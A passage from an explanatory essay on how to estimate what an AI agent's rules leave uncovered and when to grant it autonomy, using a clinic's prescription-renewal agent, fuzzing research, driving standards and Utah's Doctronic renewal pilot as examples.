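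These figures are ceilings, so the true rate may be far lower. They also depend on the cases being independent. If the 1,250 renewals came from 250 patients with five each, and the agent treats a patient the same way every time, the clinic has in effect tested only 250 cases, and its ceiling is 1.2%.

### Omissions seen only once

A bigger sample will usually reveal some failures. The clinic can repair the rule for each kind it finds, but it also wants to know how likely the next case is to reveal a new kind. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate for this sort of problem while breaking German codes in the Second World War:

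> Chance that the next case shows a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / cases reviewed

If 2,000 cases reveal 12 kinds of omission that each appear only once, the estimated chance that the next case reveals a new kind is 12/2,000, or 0.6%. Kinds that appear more than once don't affect the estimate.

This works because the next patient is much like a case removed from the 2,000. A removed case shows an omission that the other 1,999 don't only if that kind of omission appeared exactly once. Removing each case in turn finds 12 such cases, so the chance that the next patient shows a new kind of omission is about 12 in 2,000.

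*Forking* (2026) gives an exact version. If a kind has probability *p*, the chance of seeing it exactly once in *n* + 1 cases is (*n* + 1) × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Dividing by *n* + 1 leaves *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is the chance that the first *n* cases miss that kind and the next one is of that kind. Summing over all kinds gives the chance that the next case is of a new kind.

The true chance could be higher than the estimated 0.6%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that holds however common or rare the different kinds of case are. For 2,000 cases, it puts the true chance within about 11 percentage points of the estimate, with 95% confidence. The error is probably much smaller in practice.

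The clinic also has to keep recording cases of omissions it has already repaired. If it stopped counting pregnant patients after adding a pregnancy clause, pregnancy would still count as a kind seen only once, and the estimate would be too high.

### What software testers found

Software testers have the same problem when they run a program on millions of random inputs and nothing crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares them to ecologists sampling insects in a rain forest. Each input is an insect, and the path it takes through the program is its species.

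One test used a library that reads JPEG images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was 0.8 in a million. A crash would also have counted as a new species, so these figures are upper bounds on the chance that the next input causes a crash. Estimates based instead on the time since the last new path appeared jumped by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds.

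It is harder to estimate how many species are left than how likely one is to turn up next. A standard formula for the number left is:

> Kinds still unseen ≈ (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice)

With 12 kinds of omission seen once and 6 seen twice, the clinic would expect about 12 more kinds. In the JPEG test, the formula gave an estimate of about 1,430 missing paths after 12 hours. The estimated total at the end of a week implied that only about 460 had been missing at the 12-hour mark.

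Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that the Good-Turing estimate is usually much too high when the "species" are pieces of code, because one unusual input can run hundreds of new pieces. They instead counted the inputs that ran code no other input had run. In a 24-hour test of a font library, 425 pieces of code had run exactly once, but they came from 59 inputs. When the researchers ran the same number of inputs again, 58 reached new code. Across eight programs, the new method's median error was a fifth of the old one's.

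A clinic should likewise count charts rather than omissions, since one complicated patient may reveal four omissions. The estimate is also likely to be a poor guide to serious harm. In four programs with known bugs, even the improved method's average error was 38 to 348 times the true chance of finding a new bug, because most new code is harmless.

Those errors were cautious, but estimates can also be too low if discoveries change what testers look at next. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. In Lee and Böhme's tests, one estimator meant to deal with it gave estimates that were, on average, at least 100 times too low for every program. A clinician who finds a pregnant patient in her random sample should search for others, but she should keep the charts she finds that way out of the sample.

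The ecological approach can also help a clinic that has found no failures, if it counts kinds of patient instead of kinds of omission. If 60 of 2,000 patients each had a combination of conditions that no other patient had, about 3% of future patients will have a combination the clinic has never seen. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends this estimate to combinations that have appeared too few times for anyone to rely on the results.

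### When to stop reviewing

Reviewing batches until one contains no failures can make the failure rate seem lower than it is. If the true rate is 1.2%, a batch of 250 cases has about a 5% chance of containing no failures. A clinic that reviews up to ten such batches and stops at the first clean one has about a 40% chance of finding one and wrongly concluding that the rate is below 1.2%.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) calculate a ceiling on the chance that the next case shows a new kind of failure. A failure can count as new if no existing repair would have prevented it. The ceiling is valid at every point during testing, so a developer can check it after each case and stop when it is low enough. On records of real work by coding agents, it was lower than a ceiling based on Good-Turing, even when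 the Good-Turing version made no allowance for repeated checks.

If the clinic fixes every failure in its sample and runs the new rule on the same 2,000 cases, it will find no failures. The rule of three doesn't apply to that result because the clinic wrote the new rule to fit those cases, so it needs to test the rule on new cases.

### Comparing two reviewers

A clinic can also estimate what is missing before the agent handles any patients, by having two people look for omissions in the rule independently. Suppose one finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 20. If she found half of all the omissions, her 15 are half the total, so there are 30. In general:

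> Estimated total = first reviewer's count × second reviewer's count / number in common

Together they have found 25, so about five remain. Biologists call this method capture-recapture. They use it to estimate how many animals there are by marking the ones they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

With numbers this small, luck affects the estimate a lot. If the reviewers had 12 omissions in common, the same formula would give an estimate of two remaining, compared with ten or eleven if they had eight in common.

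The method has a mixed record in requirements inspections. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) used data from software professionals at NASA who had inspected documents with 15 to 29 known defects. They grouped the inspectors into teams of different sizes and compared each team's estimate with the true number. For teams of two, three of the main estimators had median errors of −36%, −45% and −52%. The estimator with the −45% error makes the same assumptions as the simple formula above. If the clinic's estimate of 30 were 45% too low, the true total would be about 54, and 29 omissions would remain instead of five.

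The clinic can't just scale its estimate up, because the error varies too much from one document to another. When Briand and colleagues scaled up estimates for small teams, some stayed far too low and others became far too high. They recommend at least four inspectors and an estimator that accounts for some defects being harder to find than others. It is also worth asking the reviewers what share of the defects they think they found, because Briand and colleagues mention an earlier study in which inspectors guessed this and the median error was zero.

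*Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (Walia and Carver, 2008) tested capture-recapture on requirements from a student project. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second. *The Effect of the Number of Defects on Estimates* (Walia and Carver, 2008) found that a document needs 10 to 23 faults, depending on the estimator, before the method is usable, so a short rule may have too few.

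### How the estimates go wrong

Estimates from small teams are usually too low, probably because some omissions are harder to find than others. Suppose a rule has 20 easy omissions and 20 hard ones, and each of two reviewers finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each finds 20 and they have 16.4 in common, so the formula gives a total of 24.4. Together they have found 23.6, so it looks as if less than one remains, when 16.4 do.

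The estimate will be off if the reviewers aren't independent. If they discuss the rule first, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. If a pharmacist looks only for drug interactions and a receptionist only for refusals, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high. Counting "old reading" and "no date on reading" as different omissions when they are the same one also raises the estimate.

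*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how hard such errors are to notice. It used capture-recapture to estimate the number of an AI agent's unrecorded actions, with several incomplete logs in place of reviewers. When simulated losses were a fifth higher for actions that one of the logs could never show, the 95% interval contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. In a live test with 277 usable runs, the interval contained the true number in 269 runs when the logs included a record of the system's final state, but in only 10 when it relied on two similar logs of the agent's activity. The clinic might therefore learn more by comparing one reviewer's list with patients' complaints than by adding a second reviewer who reads the same charts.

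**Reviewers miss failures.** When a study reports that a treatment had no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the clinician recognizes only half of the failures she sees, the ceiling from 250 clean cases doubles from 1.2% to 2.4%. If she can't see phone notes, her sample provides no ceiling on renewals for patients who refused by phone. The clinic can test her by slipping known failures into the sample, a method software testers have used since the 1970s. But Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted defects are easier to find than real ones, so she may do better on the test than in her normal work.

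**Future cases differ from the sample.** Böhme warns that the estimates apply only to inputs the testing tool can generate. If no kind of patient will be more than four times as common next year as in the sample, the clinic can multiply its 1.2% ceiling by four, to 4.8%. This doesn't work for patients of a kind that was never in the sampled population, such as those of a maternity unit that opens next year.

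### A grave omission behind a low rate

Even an accurate ceiling on the failure rate can be falsely reassuring. Suppose one renewal in 200 is for a pregnant patient, and the clinic still uses its original rule, which mishandles all of them. If nothing else is wrong, the failure rate is 0.5%. A random sample of 250 renewals has a 29% chance of including no pregnant patients. The clinic could then correctly report a failure rate below 1.2% while sending lisinopril to 50 pregnant patients in every 10,000 renewals.

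The overall rate does not show this because it counts all failures equally and averages them over all patients. A Good-Turing estimate has the same weakness, since it gives the chance of meeting a new kind of omission but not how much harm the omission would do.

The clinic can apply the rule of three to pregnant patients separately. If it reviews 1,000 random renewals, about five will be for pregnant patients. Even if the agent handled all five correctly, its failure rate among pregnant patients could be as high as 45%. (This figure comes from the exact formula because the sample is too small for the 3/*n* shortcut.) To lower that limit to 1.2%, the agent would have to handle 250 pregnant patients' renewals correctly, with no failures. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 50,000 renewals, so the clinic should instead search its records for pregnant patients or test the agent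 on invented ones.

It can do this only for dangers it already knows about. If an unknown omission affects one patient in 10,000, a random sample of 2,000 has an 82% chance of missing it. Lowering the upper bound on the overall failure rate to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 reviews without a failure, or about six years at 20 charts per working day.

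## Deciding whether a specification is complete enough for autonomy

The clinic can't wait until its rule covers every patient, so it has to decide how incomplete the rule can be. That depends partly on the agent, since an omission does no harm if the agent notices it and asks. It also depends on what the clinic and its patients gain when nobody has to approve each renewal.

### Weighing the benefit against the expected loss

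A first calculation needs four quantities:

- *u* is the share of cases that are uncovered.
- *m* is the share of those that the agent fails to notice.
- *L* is the average loss when it acts on a case it failed to notice.
- *B* is the average net benefit per case of letting it act alone, leaving those losses aside.

Autonomy pays only if:

> *u* × *m* × *L* < *B*

Suppose 2% of renewals are uncovered, the agent misses half of them, each miss costs $500 on average, and acting alone saves $4 per renewal. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × 500 = $5 per renewal. That is more than $4, so the nurse should keep approving renewals. If the agent missed only 25%, the loss would be $2.50 and autonomy would pay. (Several of the agents in the tests described earlier missed more than half the gaps, so 50% isn't a pessimistic figure.)

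The rule is equally incomplete in both calculations. Halving *u* to 1% would have had the same effect as halving *m*, so better detection can substitute for a more complete specification. This helps the clinic, which can have the agent ask every patient a question without first working out everything the answers might reveal.

But asking questions costs money. Suppose the agent cuts its miss rate to 25% by referring an additional one in five renewals to a clinician, and each referral takes $10 of the clinician's time. That adds an average of $2 per renewal, which reduces *B* from $4 to $2, and the agent fails the test again.

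The calculation also assumes that the nurse catches every uncovered renewal. If she would miss 20% of them, removing her raises the expected loss by only 0.02 × (0.5 − 0.2) × 500 = $3, and the agent that failed now passes. The clinic should therefore measure her miss rate too.

The clinic will rarely know *u* and *m* separately, but it can estimate their product by reviewing a random sample of the agent's renewals. By the rule of three, *n* reviews without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/*n* on that product, so the clinic needs more than 3*L*/*B* reviews without a failure. That threshold is 375 with these numbers, and would be 37,500 if the average loss were $50,000.

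### Where averages mislead

An average loss of $500 could mean that every missed patient loses $500, or that 99 in 100 lose $10 and the other loses $49,010. The inequality gives the same result in both cases, but they call for different decisions. If the agent prescribes too few tablets, the pharmacy can correct the mistake and the clinic can fix its rule. But nobody can undo the injury if lisinopril harms a developing fetus, and the clinic learns about the omission too late for that family. It is better to take irreversible harms out of the average and give each one its own limit, or to keep the agent from handling the patients at risk.

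The inequality also adds gains and losses as if they went to the same person. At a miss rate of 25%, 10,000 renewals bring $40,000 in benefits and $25,000 in losses, a net gain. But the losses fall on about 50 patients, who lose $500 each on average and may have gained only a slightly faster renewal. A patient who understands the risk can accept it for the convenience, but her unborn child can't, and neither can a road worker put at risk by someone else's driverless taxi. Such people have a reasonable complaint even if total gains exceed total losses.

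Averages also don't show whether mistakes happen together. Suppose 1,000 clinics each employ a clerk, and each clerk has a 1-in-1,000 chance every year of starting to misread the rule. On average, one clinic a year has the problem. Now replace the clerks with 1,000 copies of one agent, whose yearly update has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing the same fault. The average is still one clinic a year, but in almost every year no clinic has the problem, and in a rare year all 1,000 do. Pharmacists who could catch one clinic's mistakes might then be overwhelmed, or might take the new pattern for a change in medical advice.

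Copies also have an advantage, because a single repair fixes the problem at every clinic. The developer can get much of that advantage at less risk by sending each update to a few clinics first.

### Operating domains

If *u* is too high across all patients, the clinic can let the agent act alone only where *u* is low. Engineers who build driverless cars have long thought about limits like this. J3016, SAE International's standard for levels of driving automation, calls the conditions a system is designed for its "operational design domain". These can include types of road, places, weather and times of day.

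J3016's levels differ partly in who must act when the car leaves its domain. At level 3, the car alerts a person on board, who must be ready to take over. At level 4, nobody has to be ready, so the car itself must reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. A level 5 car has no such limits. An agent that handles renewals at night, when no clinician is on call, resembles a level 4 car because it has to leave each patient reasonably safe without help.

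Stopping isn't always safe. A car that stops in a freeway lane may cause a crash, and a patient may run out of tablets if the agent stops. A short supply is a sensible fallback for the patient whose reading is three years old but would harm the pregnant patient, so the clinic needs a separate fallback for each way of leaving the domain.

ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, provides a common structure for describing a domain, with conditions sorted into scenery (such as road types and junctions), the environment (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic). A clinic could make similar headings for drugs, patients and the records the agent can read. The clinic also has to decide whether to list what is inside the domain and treat everything else as outside, or to list only what is outside. If nobody thought of a patient with an implanted heart pump, the agent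 will refer her under the first approach but treat her like any other patient under the second.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe in its domain. The developer has to consider how the product could leave that domain and whether it would detect that it had. Once the product is in use, the developer must also track measurements that would reveal a false assumption in the argument.

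Restricting a system to a domain is useful only if the system can tell when it has left that domain. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and that it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. The cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. A car can use a map to tell that it is on a freeway, but it has to recognize for itself that a lane closed an hour ago.

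The suspension was reasonable even though Waymo's average record is very good. The company found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But a car that enters a closure at freeway speed could kill a road worker who never agreed to the risk, and several cars had made the same mistake. California also let the cars keep driving on the streets where they were doing well, which it could do because permission could be split by type of road.

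### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's pilot is the closest thing to a real licence for the clinic's agent. The state waived some of its rules so that Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is in force despite the word "Draft" in its title. The parties signed it in October 2025, and the service started in January.

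The agreement lists 192 drugs, including lisinopril. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a treatment plan. The patient makes the request herself, proves her identity and sends a photograph of her medication. The system then checks a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in her health. It must pass the case to a doctor if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if information conflicts or if the case is too complex. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

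This design mostly solves the problem of the patient who refused lisinopril, because the system does nothing unless she asks for a renewal. It may not catch the problems in the other two cases. The agreement's list of required questions covers "new medical events" but doesn't mention pregnancy, and the agreement doesn't require a recent blood pressure reading. The system has to ask whether the drug is working, but high blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so the patient may not know.

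The exclusions are less clear than they look. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) lists them as controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet lisinopril is on the permitted list, and its US label calls for periodic checks of kidney function and potassium. The memorandum argues that the list already leaves out the drugs for which a full health record would matter most, but it also proposes requiring recent laboratory results for several drugs still on the list, including the blood thinner apixaban.

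Physicians' review of the system's decisions has three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Published accounts disagree about whether the agreement's figure of 250 refers to patients or prescriptions. The agreement explicitly specifies the first 250 patients, whatever they take, and Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the same figure. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) describes it as the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The permitted drugs fall into nine classes, so that reading would require 2,250 reviews before any renewal went out unreviewed,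 including 250 for drugs that prevent blood clots. The actual terms work out to only about 1.3 patients per drug, so the first phase could end before anyone had requested some of the drugs.

The agreement also names what to measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system, without setting a pass mark.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that they learned of the agreement only after the service had started. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that a patient's situation has often changed after six months. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready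 to take over your prescriptions?* that Smith was especially worried about blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. This is a good answer to the demand for an immediate suspension, but it doesn't address the board's main point, which is about what happens once physicians review only a sample of renewals.

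The memorandum makes a better case for the later phases. Utah pharmacists may already give some emergency refills from dispensing records alone, and 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. Without an automated renewal, these adults may get no renewal at all, so *B* in the inequality is large for them. But the memorandum concedes that a full record matters most in long-term illness, and that a pharmacy database may not show a recent pregnancy. The Office considered requiring access to the patient's health record, or a free telehealth appointment, for renewal. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage both and record why patients decline.

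### What the pilot's data show

The state published results for the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

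A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. If exactly the other 3% were mistakes, a $4 benefit per renewal would justify autonomy only if the average mistake cost less than about $133. The actual average may well be lower, since Doctronic's analysis rated none of the disagreements it reported in the early months above "minor-to-moderate risk". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had also received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months.

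The bigger problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If it never asked about pregnancy, a physician reading its notes could honestly agree with a renewal that would harm the patient's child. Agreement measures how well the system reasons from the facts it has, but it is a poor measure of whether the system collected the facts it needed. The American College of Physicians (ACP) also warns that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

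The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agree with the system as often as with each other, which is encouraging, although they were all reading the same notes.

Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would save patients time, but it could also raise the miss rate, so the earlier reviews would no longer be good evidence. The Office says it welcomes the caution and isn't rushing to reduce it. That seems right, because an unnecessary referral takes only a few minutes of a doctor's time. Fortune's (2026) coverage of the launch cites the argument that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale.

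The pilot also shows how omissions can come to light after launch. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, and the memorandum proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It also proposed that Doctronic ask patients on certain blood thinners about bleeding, other drugs and planned procedures before every refill, and escalate if any answer is yes. Under that rule, Smith's patient with the ulcer might reach a doctor. Several Utah clinical experts had reviewed the drug list before launch and had other risky drugs removed, but other reviewers found these problems later.

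Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. The agreement's initial 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months. It is unclear whether Utah granted the extension, or whether any prescription renewal has gone out without a physician's approval. The state's slides mention about 40 proposals for new pilots.

### Certificates and licences

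*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a more general tool, the "autonomy certificate". An independent body would assess an agent and certify the highest of the paper's five levels at which it may operate, given its capabilities and environment. One suggested test measures how much user help the agent needs to reach a set success rate.

Utah's slides list four long-term models for regulating medical AI. The table compares them with autonomy certificates and UL 4600 safety cases.

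| Proposal | What permission rests on | How an omission could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy certificate | An independent assessment of the agent in a given environment | A good success rate can hide a rare but grave failure. |
| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, for a stated domain | The argument may leave out a danger nobody thought of. |
| Collaborative practice | Continuing oversight by a physician | The physician may see only what the agent collected. |
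| Physician-style licence | Evaluated training, a monitored "digital residency" and later enforcement | General competence doesn't show that the rule for one drug is adequate. |
| Clinical trial | Results from structured, monitored trials | The trial may exclude pregnant patients. |
| Lifecycle management | Monitoring for adverse outcomes and changes in the model | Somebody may suffer harm before anyone notices. |

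Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania argues that medical AI needs common standards like those that medicine adopted in the early 20th century, and that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. But an exam for doctors can leave out a great deal because every candidate has lived among people. Examiners don't check whether a new doctor would respect a message that a patient no longer wants her tablets. An agent could pass the same exam and still ignore that message.

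An agent can also change faster than a doctor, because a company can replace the model behind it overnight. The health law scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after adoption without the scrutiny it received before adoption. A certificate should therefore name the model version, its instructions and the records it can read. For the clinic, a safety case for one drug, followed by a monitored trial period, would probably be more useful than a general licence to prescribe.

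### What a licence should rest on

For lisinopril, the clinic should start with a written domain and a fallback for every way a case can fall outside it. Each known grave danger then needs its own test. For pregnancy, the test could be 250 cases without a failure, as calculated earlier. The pregnancy should appear in different places across these cases, because an agent that reads the pregnancy field perfectly may still ignore a midwife's letter.

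Someone must also review a random sample of ordinary renewals with more information than the agent had. In Utah, that would mean phoning some patients or obtaining their full health records, instead of rereading the system's notes. The clinic should review the nurse's past approvals in the same way, so that it can compare the agent with her actual performance. Since the arrangement depends on referrals, the clinic should also have evidence that clinicians answer them in time.

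The company that sells the agent shouldn't judge this evidence. Doctors have an interest too. The health policy director of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, says that resistance to medical AI comes mainly from fears about income and jobs. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it exists partly to foster innovation, though it can't grant an agreement without the agency that regulates the industry. An independent assessor should therefore run the tests, with clinicians and patients helping to choose the cases, and the regulator should make the decision. Publishing the cases afterwards would let others find what all these groups missed.

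Whoever holds the licence should also pay for the harm. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited most claims to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for the pilot's renewals. Holding the company liable is fairer to patients and gives it a reason to look for omissions itself, because it then bears *L*.

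### When to revoke it

Utah can end its agreement at any time and for any reason, but the agreement doesn't name a medical event that would suspend the service automatically. A regulator under pressure may find it hard to use such a broad power, so it helps to fix some triggers in advance:

- **A grave failure that the licence was supposed to rule out.** One renewal for a patient with a recorded pregnancy should suspend the agent for everyone who could be pregnant, and the clinic should search past renewals for others.
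- **Too many failures in the monthly sample.** The limit should come from the inequality, with a margin for failures the reviewers miss.
- **A change to the model, its instructions or its sources of information.** If phone notes stop reaching the agent after a software update, its earlier tests no longer apply.
- **A change in medical advice.** A new warning on the label should suspend renewals of that drug until somebody has checked the rule.
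- **Unanswered referrals.** If clinicians stop answering, escalation no longer protects anyone.

The licence should also expire on a fixed date, so that keeping it requires new evidence. Most suspensions can be partial, as California's was for Waymo. If the rule mishandles pregnancy, the agent can keep renewing lisinopril for 70-year-old men while the clinic fixes the rule.

Even a partial suspension requires someone to take over the work. At five minutes each, 10,000 renewals a year take about 830 hours, or nearly half of a full-time job. If the clinic has reassigned the nurse's hours and nobody remembers how she did the work, it will be tempted to leave a faulty agent running. The clinic should have her keep doing a share of the renewals by hand, which would also provide fresh decisions to compare with the agent's.
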